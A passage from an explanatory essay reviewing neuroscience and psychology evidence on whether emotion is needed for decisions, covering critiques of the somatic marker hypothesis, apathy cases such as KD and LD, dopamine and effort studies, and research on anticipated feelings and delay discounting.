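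This removes the main reason to think that bodily signals come before conscious knowledge. It doesn't rule out such signals, since Maia and McClelland didn't measure sweating or test any patients. They acknowledged this when Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005. They argued that ordinary knowledge is enough to explain how healthy people play, so the game gives no special support to somatic markers.

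Defenders of the hypothesis can accept this. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, a 2015 article on neuroscience and social theory, reports their reply that critics wrongly assume markers must be unconscious or replace reasoning. But if players can have both markers and conscious knowledge, their good choices could come from either. Elliot is more of a problem for Maia and McClelland, because he knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway, so the knowledge that seems to be enough for a healthy player wasn't enough for him.

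Healthy players aren't as sensible as the usual description suggests, either. When Chiu and colleagues went back to the 2004 data, they found that the group with the original questions had taken these numbers of cards on average:

- A: 14.4
- B: 27.0
- C: 30.65
- D: 27.95

Players chose deck B, which loses money over time, almost as often as deck D, which makes money. In both decks, nine cards in ten win. Chiu and colleagues conclude that players prefer decks that win often, and they cite a review in which 58 of 86 papers fit that conclusion. If somatic markers steer healthy people away from bad decks, they don't do so very well with deck B.

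Chiu and colleagues overstate their case, though, when they say this strategy loses money in the end. The good decks gain $25 a card on average and the bad decks lose $25, so 58.6 good cards and 41.4 bad ones should leave a player about $430 ahead.

### Unlearning a good deck

The researchers Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah proposed a different explanation of the patients' play. The patients may be able to learn what a deck is worth but have trouble changing their minds about it later. Someone who takes eight cards from deck B has won $800 and has good reason to like the deck. To play well, she has to change her mind when the ninth card costs her $1,250.

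Fellows and Farah tested this in 2003 with a much simpler task, called reversal learning. The player learns that one of two stimuli wins and the other loses, and then the experimenter swaps them without warning. Patients with ventromedial damage had trouble adjusting to the swap. In 2005, they rearranged the gambling decks so that the penalties came early and the bad decks never looked attractive. Patients with this damage then played about as well as healthy people.

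This second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the patients lacked a warning signal that everyone needs when the future is uncertain. The reordered decks were just as uncertain, and the bad ones still paid $100 a card. But difficulty with reversal doesn't fully explain the patients' choices either. Schneider and Koenigs describe a later study with two decks that differed only in how likely they were to win. The patients were worse than other people both at learning which deck was better and at switching when the odds changed. In the original game, they did leave a bad deck after a penalty, but they seemed unable to keep the lesson in mind.

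### Players whose bodies send fewer signals

If good play depends on signals from the body, people who can't receive those signals should play badly. Damasio says that spinal cord injuries change patients' state of mind because their brains get less information from their bodies. But in 2001, North and O'Carroll found that such patients played the gambling task as well as healthy people. In 2004, Heims and colleagues also found normal play in people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that damages the nerves that control heart rate, sweating and other automatic responses.

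In both groups, the brain still received some signals from the body. Spinal injuries spare the vagus nerve, which connects the brain to the heart and gut without passing through the spinal cord, and hormones reach the brain through the blood. Most of the patients had also had normal bodily reactions for decades before they became ill or injured, so their brains might have learned to use the as-if loop instead.

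The as-if loop protects the hypothesis but considerably weakens it. If the brain can mark a deck as bad without any change in the body, a somatic marker is just a stored record of how bad the deck has been. That is close to what Sutskever means by a value function, and a program could store the same record as a number. The hypothesis would still include the claim that human brains store value as simulated bodily states, but normal play by people with damaged nerves is not evidence for that claim.

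In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls calls the evidence against bodily responses as an important source of emotion "rather overwhelming", and he regards the somatic marker hypothesis as a weakened version of the nineteenth-century theory that emotions are perceptions of bodily change. He also criticises Damasio's suggestion that the body might add up all the rewards and punishments in a situation and that the brain could read off the total. A brain that has already evaluated each reward and punishment has little need to route them through the body. A single bodily state would also be a poor way to compare four decks, since a person couldn't tell from a tight stomach which deck caused it.

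### A game that the patients won

People who keep taking risks after a loss do badly in the gambling task, but Shiv and colleagues (2005) designed a game in which such people would do well. In each of 20 rounds, players could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that returned either nothing or $2.50. A bet returned $1.25 on average (0.5 × $2.50), more than the dollar they could keep, so the best policy was to bet every time.

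Healthy players bet in about 58% of rounds. Patients with damage to parts of the brain involved in emotion, including the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala, bet in about 84%. The difference was greatest just after a losing bet, when healthy players bet again about 41% of the time and the patients about 85%. The patients finished with $25.70 on average and the healthy players with $22.80, but some of that gap was luck. At those betting rates, the expected averages were about $24.20 for the patients and $22.90 for the healthy players, a gap less than half as large.

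The result is good evidence that feelings about recent losses can make planning worse, but weaker evidence that the patients were good planners. They may have bet so often because they had worked out the odds, or because losses didn't deter them. The second explanation would also explain why they lost money at the gambling task. Other studies that Schneider and Koenigs review also found that patients with ventromedial damage took more risks than other people. Indifference to losses makes money in one game and loses it in the other, so neither game alone can show whether people need emotion to make good decisions.

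### Preferences that don't stay put

Both games involve risk and learning, which makes it hard to tell what has gone wrong. Simple questions about preference involve neither. In studies that Schneider and Koenigs review, Fellows and Farah asked people which of two foods, colours or famous people they liked better, and patients with ventromedial damage answered less consistently than other people. Camille and colleagues likewise found that such patients were less likely to choose in line with a stable ranking, in which someone who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums also prefers apples to plums.

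Preferences can be more or less inconsistent. Someone choosing between each pair of three foods can answer in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and two of these are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A person with no preferences who answered at random would therefore contradict herself a quarter of the time. Schneider and Koenigs describe the patients as having trouble maintaining values, which is less extreme than having none.

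Unstable values would be enough to cause much of what went wrong for Elliot. The planner shopping for a bicycle lamp goes to shop A if the lamp is worth 10 points and to shop B if it is worth 4. If the value kept drifting between 4 and 10 on the way, the planner would keep turning round, even though its predictions about the shops were correct and it had never felt anything.

Reber and colleagues (2017) gave patients an outcome devaluation test like the one used with rats. After eating their fill of one food, healthy people chose it less often, but patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing it, so their choices were less goal-directed in the technical sense. The patients were acting on an outdated value, as the rats did before they tasted sugar water while thirsty, but the patients' value stayed outdated even after they had eaten the food.

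### Whether they lack feeling or valuation

If the patients' poor choices come from a lack of feeling, patients who choose badly should reliably feel less. The evidence is mixed. In the studies Schneider and Koenigs collect, one group of patients reported sharp drops in negative emotion, while another reported more negative feeling in general and normal responses when experimenters tried to change their mood. One study found that patients felt less regret when a gamble they had turned down would have paid better. Another found normal regret, except in patients whose damage was further to the side. War veterans with ventromedial damage had lower rates of depression than others with head injuries, which suggests that their emotional life had changed in some way.

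Valuation seems to fail more consistently, though sometimes the failure is surprisingly narrow. Camille and colleagues found that patients couldn't tell which of two decks was paying off but could still learn which of two hand movements was. A general loss of feeling about winning and losing should have affected both. The results make more sense if the damaged region tracks the value of objects and another region tracks the value of actions.

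Hornak and Bramham (2003) link the lower and inner parts of the frontal lobes both to learning about rewards and to feeling emotion. Damage there could therefore impair both without either depending on the other, like the dead battery in Sloman's example. I find this more plausible than the view that the patients decide badly because they feel less, but the two are hard to separate, since the patients' missing reactions are mostly anticipatory. Someone whose brain can't retain how bad deck B is may well not dread it, so the missing dread could be a result of the failure to retain the deck's value rather than its cause.

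To tell these apart, researchers would need people who have lost the anticipatory reaction but not their sense of what things are worth. People with pure autonomic failure come closest, at least for the bodily part of the reaction, and they avoid the bad decks about as well as anyone else.

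## Patients who lose the drive to act but keep the ability

Elliot would start sorting a client's documents and then get lost in the job, whereas someone with auto-activation deficit may never start but can sort them competently when a colleague asks. The disorder usually follows damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain that help to start and control actions. Laplane and Dubois (2001) describe patients who produce few actions, thoughts or feelings on their own and typically say their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them. With stimulation, their behaviour, reasoning and emotions become normal. Patients with inertia from frontal damage don't recover this way when prompted.

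Neurologists also call the condition psychic akinesia, athymhormia or loss of psychic self-activation. Many regard it as the most severe form of apathy, which is a lasting reduction in self-started, goal-directed behaviour. These patients seem to keep the ability to plan and act but lose whatever normally prompts them to use it, so the condition bears closely on whether planning alone is enough for human beings to pursue goals.

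### KD

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes the best-studied case, a 41-year-old man called KD. Strokes on both sides of his brain had damaged the inner part of the globus pallidus, through which the basal ganglia send out most of their signals. The researchers began testing him nine months after the strokes.

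KD recovered physically within days, but he went from being exuberant and outgoing to being reserved. He lost his job and then didn't apply for unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but after moving flats he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most of the day at home, waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. In conversation he gave short answers and asked nothing. He knew he had changed but didn't seem very concerned.

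His intelligence was normal, and three neurologists found nothing wrong with his strength, coordination or speed of movement. He scored 8 out of 12 for loss of initiative and interest, where anything above 4 is abnormal. But he didn't complain of low mood, and he scored below the range for depression on three standard scales. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* cites a survey in which fewer than half of British neurologists and psychiatrists thought that disorders of drive were distinct from depression.

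Adam and colleagues tested KD with a game based on traffic lights. He looked at a red light, which turned amber and then green, and on green he had to move his eyes to a target. The faster he moved, the more he won:

reward = 150 × e^(−t/100) pence

Here t is the time in milliseconds between the green light and the start of the eye movement. The fine for moving before green was 10p. The amber light lasted about three-quarters of a second, but its length varied, so nobody could predict exactly when the green would come.

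People need about 200 milliseconds to prepare an eye movement. Someone who waits for green and moves after 280 milliseconds wins only 9p, while someone who prepares during amber and happens to move 63 milliseconds after green wins 80p. Even if half of these early attempts come too soon and lose 10p, they're worth about 35p each on average (0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 10), so a player who wants money should gamble.

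Healthy men of about KD's age did gamble. On average, 42% of their eye movements were early, meaning they came before the light turned green or too soon afterward to be a reaction. Half of these, or 21% of the total, were correct anticipations that won money, and the rest earned fines. Only 8% of KD's movements were early, and only 2.2% of his total were correct anticipations. The healthy men also gambled more over time, from about 31% of the first hundred trials to 45% of the third hundred, while KD stayed at 7% or 8%. KD typically waited for the green light and moved about 250 milliseconds after it, which isn't slow.

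Adam and colleagues also gave KD a task without fines, in which a target appeared on the left or the right and only one side paid. Healthy people moved their eyes to the target after 206 milliseconds when it was on the paying side and 219 when it was on the other. KD took 235 and 236 milliseconds. Indifference to the money explains why he was hardly any faster on the paying side, which can't be due to the fear of fines that might have affected him in the earlier task.

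### What the drugs changed

Adam and colleagues then gave KD levodopa (L-dopa), the drug that restored dopamine in mice that couldn't make their own. An hour after a single dose, he began to gamble. His early movements rose from 14% in the first hundred trials to 43% in the last hundred, and most of them were well timed. He also moved faster to the paying side, after 211 milliseconds versus 238. The same dose did not significantly change how quickly healthy volunteers moved or how much they won.

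KD stayed on levodopa for months and became moderately less apathetic. His doctors thought a different drug might help more, so they gradually withdrew the levodopa. After four weeks without medication, he again made few early movements, his winnings fell back to 13.7p a trial, and he no longer moved significantly faster to the paying side. He then started on ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors.

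| | Early movements | Correct anticipations | Average winnings per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy men | 42% | 21% | 18p |
| KD before treatment | 8% | 2.2% | 14p |
| KD after 24 weeks on levodopa | 33.4% | 23.6% | 23.2p |
| KD in his fourth week on ropinirole | 45.2% | 27.4% | 27.3p |

On ropinirole, he won as much as the best of the healthy men. He talked more spontaneously, took more interest in what was going on around him and found a job. His apathy score fell from 8 to 4, which is within the normal range. (Drugs of this kind can also make some people gamble or shop compulsively.)

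KD lost most of his gains when he stopped taking levodopa, so practice can't explain them, and the drug probably did more than help him learn the game. But he had no placebo session, so he may have tried harder because he expected the drug to work. That explanation is less likely for the second task, where on levodopa he became faster towards the paying side and, after twelve weeks, slightly slower towards the other.

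It is harder to say what the strokes had taken away. Healthy men varied widely in how often they gambled (the standard deviation was 19 percentage points), so some presumably gambled nearly as seldom as KD did. The changes in his own scores are stronger evidence than the gap between him and the average. A brain scan showed that the nerve cells supplying the region with dopamine were intact, so the drugs weren't replacing lost dopamine. Part of his globus pallidus had survived, and the drugs may have strengthened signals through that remaining tissue. Someone whose globus pallidus was completely destroyed might not have responded.

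None of the tests measured how much KD enjoyed winning. He became more responsive to money and then more active, but the results can't show whether he also began to feel more.

### Sweating for money without squeezing for it

Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, did measure a bodily sign of emotion. They had thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit squeeze a hand grip in two tasks. In one, the experimenters told the patients how hard to squeeze. In the other, the patients could win various amounts of money, and how much they won depended on how hard they squeezed. The comparison group was thirteen unmedicated people with Parkinson's disease, which destroys cells that make dopamine.

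Both groups adjusted their grip equally well when following instructions. Both also sweated similarly in response to the money, which Schmidt and colleagues took as a sign that the patients had evaluated it emotionally. But only the patients with Parkinson's disease squeezed harder for large sums than for small ones; those with auto-activation deficit did not. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage disconnects movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards.

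This is some of the best evidence that an emotional response to a reward isn't enough to make a person work for it. But people with Parkinson's disease respond less to money than healthy people do, so matching their responses doesn't prove that the patients' emotional responses were normal. Also, sweating shows arousal rather than pleasure, and it can occur in someone who feels very little.

Healthy people can work harder for a larger reward without being aware of its size. In *How the brain translates money into force*, an imaging study of hidden rewards, people squeezed harder for larger sums even when they couldn't say how much money was at stake. They may still have felt something, but the result makes it less likely that people must consciously look forward to a reward before they will work for it.

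### A patient whose drive recovered and whose planning didn't

*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) reports a three-year follow-up of LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation failed after a heroin overdose. After fifteen days in a coma, he spoke and acted only when someone stimulated him, and he described his mind as completely empty. He said he had no feelings but might have some if something exceptionally intense happened, though nobody managed to provoke any.

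Levodopa didn't help LD, even at doses of up to 750 milligrams a day. But three years after the overdose, he was choosing films to watch and going shopping regularly. He said he felt more emotion and had begun to dream again. Between 15 and 36 months after the overdose, his scores for loss of drive and for emotional indifference both improved by about 75%.

His thinking recovered a little, but much less than his drive, and his planning hardly improved. He still needed other people to direct him in complicated activities, and still did badly on tests of memory and of the mental skills used to organise behaviour. When asked for words beginning with a given letter, he produced three at 15 months and nine at 36 months, compared with about sixteen for healthy people.

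Riveros and colleagues also cite patients who lost either their drive or their ability to organise their behaviour, but not both. One man with damage to the lower part of the globus pallidus lost his drive, and another with damage to the upper part lost his ability to organise his behaviour. LD's scans fit this pattern, because the damage was worst in the upper parts of the basal ganglia, and the lower parts that mattered for motivation were mostly intact and may have recovered.

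LD's case separates drive from planning more clearly than it separates drive from feeling. He lost both his drive and his feelings, and they came back together. He may have needed the feelings to act, or one circuit may have supported both drive and feeling. Riveros and colleagues acknowledge that his injury was diffuse, with reduced blood flow in the frontal lobes, and that he had a movement disorder that could have hidden some of his motivation. His account of his recovery isn't fully reliable. He said his compulsive counting and checking had stopped, but his scores for such symptoms hadn't changed.

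### When small rewards stop counting

Apathy is far more common in Parkinson's disease than after strokes like KD's, so researchers can study it in groups of patients. *The anatomy of apathy* suggests that apathetic people may avoid effort because it seems more burdensome to them, because the reward attracts them less, or both.

Le Heron, Plant and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson’s disease*, separated these possibilities by offering people money for squeezing a grip. Each offer showed a cartoon tree with 1 to 15 apples, worth a penny each, and a bar for how hard they would have to squeeze. Participants could accept the offer or refuse it and wait for the same length of time, so refusing didn't shorten the session. The 39 patients did this once on their usual dopamine medication and once after stopping it overnight.

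On medication, the 21 apathetic patients accepted offers less often than the other 18 patients (by about 10 percentage points) and healthy people (by about 15). They mainly turned down small rewards, especially when the effort was also small. They didn't find squeezing more demanding than the others did, and once they accepted an offer, they squeezed just as hard.

This pattern differs from what we would see if every reward had lost the same fraction of its value. Suppose someone needs a reward worth more than 2 apples to make a light squeeze, and more than 10 to make a hard one. She will accept 3 apples for the light squeeze and 15 for the hard one. If apples lose half their value, those offers are worth only what 1.5 and 7.5 apples were worth before, and she should refuse both. The apathetic patients mostly refused offers like the first. Small rewards seem to have lost their value for them,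 while large ones kept most of theirs. That could do a lot of damage in everyday life, because most things worth doing, such as answering a message or making lunch, bring small rewards.

Low mood doesn't seem to be the reason. Patients with more dysphoria, the sadness and distress of depression, accepted 76% of offers, and those with less accepted 75%.

Dopamine medication made patients more willing to accept large rewards for hard squeezes, whether or not they were apathetic, and made them squeeze a little harder than they needed to. But it didn't restore the apathetic patients' interest in small rewards. *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment* describes a similar result in 62 people with Parkinson's disease. Those who were depressed accepted fewer offers, mainly because rewards motivated them much less, and medication didn't correct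 this.

Apathy and dopamine may not be so separate. Herz and Brown (2023), in *Moving, fast and slow*, describe a study by Le Bouc and colleagues in which medication did make patients more responsive to reward, and patients who responded less to reward were more apathetic. The slowness of movement typical of Parkinson's disease was instead linked to the rate at which the brain's commands activated the muscles. The studies' findings conflict on how dopamine affects apathy, but they consistently indicate that apathy isn't just difficulty in moving.

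### Depressed patients who squeezed harder after emotional pictures

People often want the things that excite them. In *Why Don't You Try Harder?*, Cléry-Melin, Schmidt and colleagues (2011) separated excitement from wanting in 22 people hospitalised with major depression and 26 healthy people. In each trial, participants looked at a pleasant, unpleasant or neutral picture unrelated to the task. They then saw a coin worth 1 cent, 10 cents or 1 euro, and the harder they squeezed, the more of it they kept.

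| Increase in grip | Depressed patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| For 1 euro instead of 1 cent | 0.4% | 17.1% |
| After an emotional picture instead of a neutral one | 3.5% | 0.0% |

The patients felt that they were trying harder for a euro than for a cent, even though their grip hardly changed. Healthy people felt that a given squeeze was easier when more money was at stake. Depressed people may therefore feel that they are making an effort even when they seem to others not to be trying.

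Unpleasant pictures strengthened the patients' grip as much as pleasant ones did, so the effect came from arousal rather than from the prospect of pleasure. The patients' emotions were strong enough to affect their muscles, but the reward had no such effect.

The result for money is much more secure than the result for pictures. In the overall analysis, the two groups differed in their response to money but not to pictures, and a difference for pictures appeared only in narrower comparisons. The euros were also imaginary, since the ethics committee thought it unfair for patients to lose real money because of their illness. Both groups knew the money was imaginary, but imaginary money may motivate people mainly by giving them a score to beat, and depressed people may care less about a score than about something they need.

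### Three kinds of apathy

In 2006, Levy and Dubois proposed that apathy can come from three different failures. Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens (2020), in *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, summarise the proposal:

- In emotional apathy, the person can't connect feelings with what she is doing or might do. Levy and Dubois link this to the lower and inner parts of the frontal lobes, including the region that Elliot had damaged, and to the lower part of the basal ganglia.
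- In cognitive apathy, she has trouble working out a plan. They link this to the outer sides of the frontal lobes and an upper part of the basal ganglia.
- In auto-activation deficit, she can't get thoughts or actions started by herself but responds fairly well to prompts. They suspect damage to the inner globus pallidus on both sides, parts of the thalamus, or the upper inner surface of the frontal lobes.

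If this is right, a person can stop pursuing goals because of a problem with emotion or for reasons that have little to do with it. Palmisano and colleagues cite a study in which patients with damage to the sides of the frontal lobes could still feel and report negative emotions but were more apathetic than patients with damage nearer the middle. They also describe people with brain injuries who talk about their plans and know what they want to do but lack the drive to begin.

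Patients don't always fit one category. LD had trouble with planning, feeling and starting actions, at least at first. KD's strokes were in the area that Levy and Dubois associate with auto-activation deficit, but they mostly affected the part of the globus pallidus strongly connected to frontal regions that evaluate rewards. His indifference to money looks more like trouble evaluating rewards than trouble starting actions.

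The evidence for the three kinds is also uneven. In *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, Del-Monte, Bayard and colleagues (2017) looked for them in earlier studies of the disease. They found good support for a link between apathy and poor memory and planning, though some studies found no link. The findings on emotion conflicted. In one study, apathetic patients were worse than others at recognising fear, anger and sadness in faces, but other studies found no such difference, and recognising an emotion isn't the same as having one. There was little evidence of auto-activation deficit in Parkinson's disease. This deficit may therefore result mostly from strokes, oxygen loss and similar injuries, and findings about apathy in one disease may not apply to another.

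### What an idle planner may be missing

A person who can plan may still do nothing if no outcome has any value to her, as with the lamp planner that stayed at home when lamps became worthless. She may also rank the outcomes properly but lack the signal that turns the best option into an action. Engineers seldom have to think about this last step because it takes one line of code in a computer program, but in people it seems to depend on brain circuits that an injury can disable.

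The experiments help somewhat to tell these apart, because they supplied a signal to start. In KD's second task, he had no trouble moving his eyes to the target when it appeared, but the money made no difference to his speed. The patients with auto-activation deficit also squeezed the grip when signalled, but no harder for more money. A missing start signal can't explain these results by itself. Either the reward mattered too little to the patients, or it mattered but didn't influence the part of the brain that controls effort. The sweating that Schmidt and colleagues measured favours the second explanation for their patients.

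In daily life, though, nobody shows KD a target when it's time to apply for benefits. He may have failed to apply because the money didn't attract him, because nothing prompted him, or for both reasons. Patients act when asked, but this doesn't settle the question, because a request both prompts them to start and gives them a new reason to act, such as pleasing the person who asked.

These patients may lack a feeling. KD showed little concern about his situation, and LD said that he felt nothing. But in the grip experiments, people who didn't work harder for a larger reward still showed signs of emotion, so emotional arousal isn't enough to make people work harder. Researchers haven't tested whether the patients lacked a more specific feeling, such as an urge to get the money.

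A signal that increases effort in proportion to the reward could explain the same behaviour, even if the patient doesn't feel it. Like the evidence from mice that lacked dopamine, the evidence from these patients suggests that the brain needs something like "wanting" to turn plans into action, but not that the wanting has to be felt.

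## Experiments on anticipated feelings and on how people plan

Experimenters can change what a healthy volunteer expects to feel, give her a drug that raises her dopamine, or set her a puzzle in which the best plan starts badly. They can't switch off all her feelings or take away the drive that KD lost, so these experiments can show what one feeling does to a choice but not how she would choose with no feelings at all. They can also show where in the planning loop a feeling acts. It might affect whether she plans, how far ahead she looks, or which outcome she prefers.

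### Acting from a feeling and acting for one

People often explain behaviour by citing an emotion, as in "he ran because he was afraid". In *How Emotion Shapes Behavior*, Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2007) think this is usually a mistake. Suppose an early human meets a tiger. If conscious fear had to come first, he would recognise the tiger, his body would become aroused, his brain would register the arousal as fear, and only then would he run. That would take at least seconds, and more likely minutes, which is too long. They propose that a quick, automatic and possibly unconscious sense that tigers are bad arises in perhaps a tenth of a second and gets him moving.

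A man who meets a tiger in a meadow is already running when he feels fear. The fear may help him run further, and afterwards it makes him think about what happened and avoid that meadow. In time he learns how different actions make him feel, and he chooses actions for the feelings he expects. On this view, conscious emotion guides behaviour mainly as feedback on past actions and as an outcome to aim for or avoid. As with dread, a planner could aim for or avoid an expected emotion without feeling anything. But the man's automatic reaction to the tiger is affect in the functional sense, so the theory doesn't describe people as unemotional planners.

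Some of the best evidence that anticipated feelings guide behavior comes from placebo experiments. In *Does Emotion Cause Behavior (Apart from Making People Do Stupid, Destructive Things)?*, Baumeister, DeWall and colleagues describe an experiment by Manucia, Baumann and Cialdini on why sad people tend to help others more. The experimenters made participants sad, then gave half of them a placebo and told them it would keep their mood the same for an hour or two whatever happened. Sadness did not make these participants more helpful. Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips later used the same method with angry people, and anger did not make them more aggressive.

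The pill removed the belief that doing something would change the mood, and the behaviour disappeared even though the sadness or anger remained. So people seem to help when sad, and lash out when angry, partly to feel better. However, someone who thinks a drug controls her mood might also take less notice of that mood, which would produce the same result. The current emotion still had a role, because without it they would have had no bad mood to escape.

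### Counting the studies

Baumeister and colleagues report that DeWall, Baumeister and Bushman looked for direct effects of emotion in more than 4,000 articles from a leading psychology journal. They found nearly 400 tests of whether an emotion explained a situation's effect on people's behaviour or judgments. The result was statistically significant in 17% of the tests on behaviour and 18% of those on judgments, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In a later version of the analysis, *How Often Does Currently Felt Emotion Predict Social Behavior and Judgment?* (2016), the figure was 22% for current emotion and 87% for anticipated emotion.

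The two percentages aren't really comparable. A typical test of current emotion has to detect two effects, such as rejection upsetting people and the upset then making them aggressive. If a study has an even chance of detecting each effect, and the chances are independent, it will detect both only a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5) even when both are real. A rate of 22% is therefore compatible with current emotion mattering quite often.

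Researchers also seem to test current emotion routinely, to rule it out as an explanation, whereas they rarely test anticipated emotion and presumably do so when they expect it to matter. DeWall and colleagues call their findings on anticipated emotion preliminary. When Schlösser and colleagues offered students a coin flip, the students also chose partly by how they felt at that moment. The analysis gives good reason to stop assuming that current emotion drives behaviour, but only weak reason to think it hardly ever does.

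### The expected pleasure of a gamble

Some economists had already built anticipated feelings into theories of choice. In regret theory, people compare what they got with what another choice would have brought them. In disappointment theory, they compare it with what the same choice could have brought them with different luck. *Decision Affect Theory* (1997) points out that neither theory includes a direct measure of these feelings. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues measured them by having people play gambles for money, one at a time, and report how they felt after seeing each result.

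Mellers and colleagues found that people felt more strongly about surprising results, and felt worse about a given result when the one they had missed was better. A simplified version of their model is:

pleasure = u(got) + d × [u(got) − u(missed)] × (1 − p)

Here u is utility, p is the probability of the player's result, and d is how much the comparison matters to her. Suppose d is 1 and utility is the number of dollars. For a player who wins $10 on a coin flip that could have paid $50, the formula gives 10 + (10 − 50) × 0.5 = −10. For a player who loses $10 when she could have lost $50, it gives −10 + (−10 + 50) × 0.5 = 10, so it predicts that the loss feels better than the win.

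They proposed that people choose the gamble they expect to feel best about on average. In the coin flip for $10 or $50, winning $50 gives a pleasure of 50 + 40 × 0.5 = 70, and winning $10 gives 10 − 40 × 0.5 = −10. The average is 30, which is also the average number of dollars. In any gamble with two outcomes, the expected elation and the expected disappointment cancel if d is the same for both, so someone who maximizes pleasure chooses exactly as someone who ignores feelings would.

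The two lead to different choices if disappointment counts for more. With d at 2 for disappointments, winning $10 gives 10 − 40 × 2 × 0.5 = −30, the average falls to 20, and she would rather have $25 for certain. But a planner that ignored feelings could also prefer the $25 if each extra dollar was worth less to it than the one before. Choices alone therefore can't show that people choose by expected pleasure. The ratings help because researchers can estimate the model's numbers from how people say they feel, then test whether those numbers predict what people choose. Mellers and colleagues found that they did.

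Even so, predicting a choice from a feeling doesn't show that the person consulted the feeling, because the things that make $50 worth choosing would also make it pleasant to win. *Choice and the Relative Pleasure of Consequences* (2000), a review of such theories, suggests that people can use anticipated guilt, dread and excitement to simulate what life would be like after each choice.

### Mistakes about future feelings

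Such a simulation is useful only if it is roughly right. People often misjudge how they will feel, and the mistakes can be serious. For example, someone with an advanced illness may have to say in advance whether she would want aggressive treatment at the end of her life, though she has never been in anything like that condition.

The best-known error in predicting feelings is overestimating how strong they will be, but much of it seems to come from how researchers ask the question. People predict quite accurately how strongly they will feel about an event. They overestimate when researchers ask how they will feel in general, and later ask how they feel without mentioning the event. Most people take the first question to mean how they will feel while thinking about the event, and clarifying it makes the error much smaller. But people making choices often do need to predict how they will feel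 in general. Someone who moves to a sunnier city, for example, will spend most of her time there thinking about something other than the weather.

Forecasts can also stay the same when the feelings that usually come with them weaken. People with more symptoms of depression feel less now about good and bad things that may happen to them, but they expect the events themselves to feel the same as people with fewer symptoms do. That fits the distinction between anticipated and anticipatory emotion. It may also help explain how someone can know she would enjoy a party and still not go.

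### People who can't imagine their own future

If people choose by picturing how a reward will feel, someone who can't picture it should make unusual choices. K.C., a man with amnesia for the events of his own life, couldn't imagine future experiences either. Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011), in *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, tested how he valued rewards he would have to wait for.

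Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait, which psychologists call delay discounting. A common formula for it is:

present value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Someone with a k of 0.005 per day values $100 in a week at about $97, in two months at about $77 and in five years at about $10. Offered $80 now, she will wait a week for the $100 but not two months. K.C.'s valuations fell systematically with the delay, and his discount rate was within the range of healthy people, whereas a person with no sense of the future might always take the money now or choose at random. Other people with amnesia have given results similar to K.C.'s, and have also shown normal sensitivity to risk.

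K.C. may still have predicted his feelings without imagining them. He could have known that $100 is pleasant to have, as he might know a fact about someone else, without picturing himself having it. He also still had feelings in the present, so the $80 may have tempted him. His choices count against the idea that people have to imagine experiencing a reward before they can weigh it.

The same method can test anticipated regret. Given a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, many people take the $3,000. When both chances are divided by four, to a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, many of the same people switch to the $4,000. This violates expected utility theory, under which dividing both chances by four shouldn't change which option is better. One explanation is that people foresee how much they would regret giving up a certain $3,000 and ending up with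 nothing.

Craver, Cova and colleagues, in *An Allais Paradox Without Mental Time Travel*, reasoned that if this explanation is right, people who can't imagine their own future shouldn't make the switch. They found that such people still do, which makes it doubtful that people need to imagine the regret vividly. They could still be following a rule such as "don't gamble with a sure thing", which they might have learned from earlier regrets.

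### What vivid imagining adds

Healthy people become more patient when they imagine the future in detail. Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *A fragile effect*, describe this finding as reliable, whereas the effect of recalling one's past appeared in only some of their three experiments. According to *A Reduction in Delay Discounting by Using Episodic Future Imagination*, brain scans link the greater patience to more activity in frontal areas that track value and interact with the hippocampus, which people use both to remember events and to imagine them.

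Both the detail of an imagined scene and the feeling in it seem to affect people's choices. *Concreteness and emotional valence of episodic future thinking* reports that each had an independent effect. The researchers didn't tell participants to imagine the events they were shown or ask afterwards what they had done, so it is hard to know how much they imagined.

Whether amnesia removes this benefit is unclear. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* cites a study in which healthy people became more willing to wait when they imagined spending the money, but patients with damage to the hippocampus didn't. *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting* raised the possibility that such damage has subtler effects than the first tests could detect. But when researchers cued patients with events from their own lives, several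 showed a normal increase in willingness to wait, even though they did badly on a separate test of imagining the future.

The questions about money also have a weakness, because nobody actually waits five years. Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023), in *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting When Delays and Rewards Are Experienced*, gave seven people with amnesia and 16 healthy people a task with real waiting. They could see a photograph partly covered by black lines straight away, or wait up to 25 seconds to see all of it. If someone waited ten seconds rather than see 60% of a picture immediately, the computer next offered 88%, and it kept adjusting the percentage until the person had no preference between the two options. Choosing the quick option didn't end the session sooner.

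The patients made normal choices about imaginary money but were unusually patient with the photographs, still choosing to wait as the delays grew longer. Patt and colleagues suggest that people can answer questions about money from general knowledge, but have to work out what a photograph is worth from recent experiences of waiting and looking, and that this requires the hippocampus.

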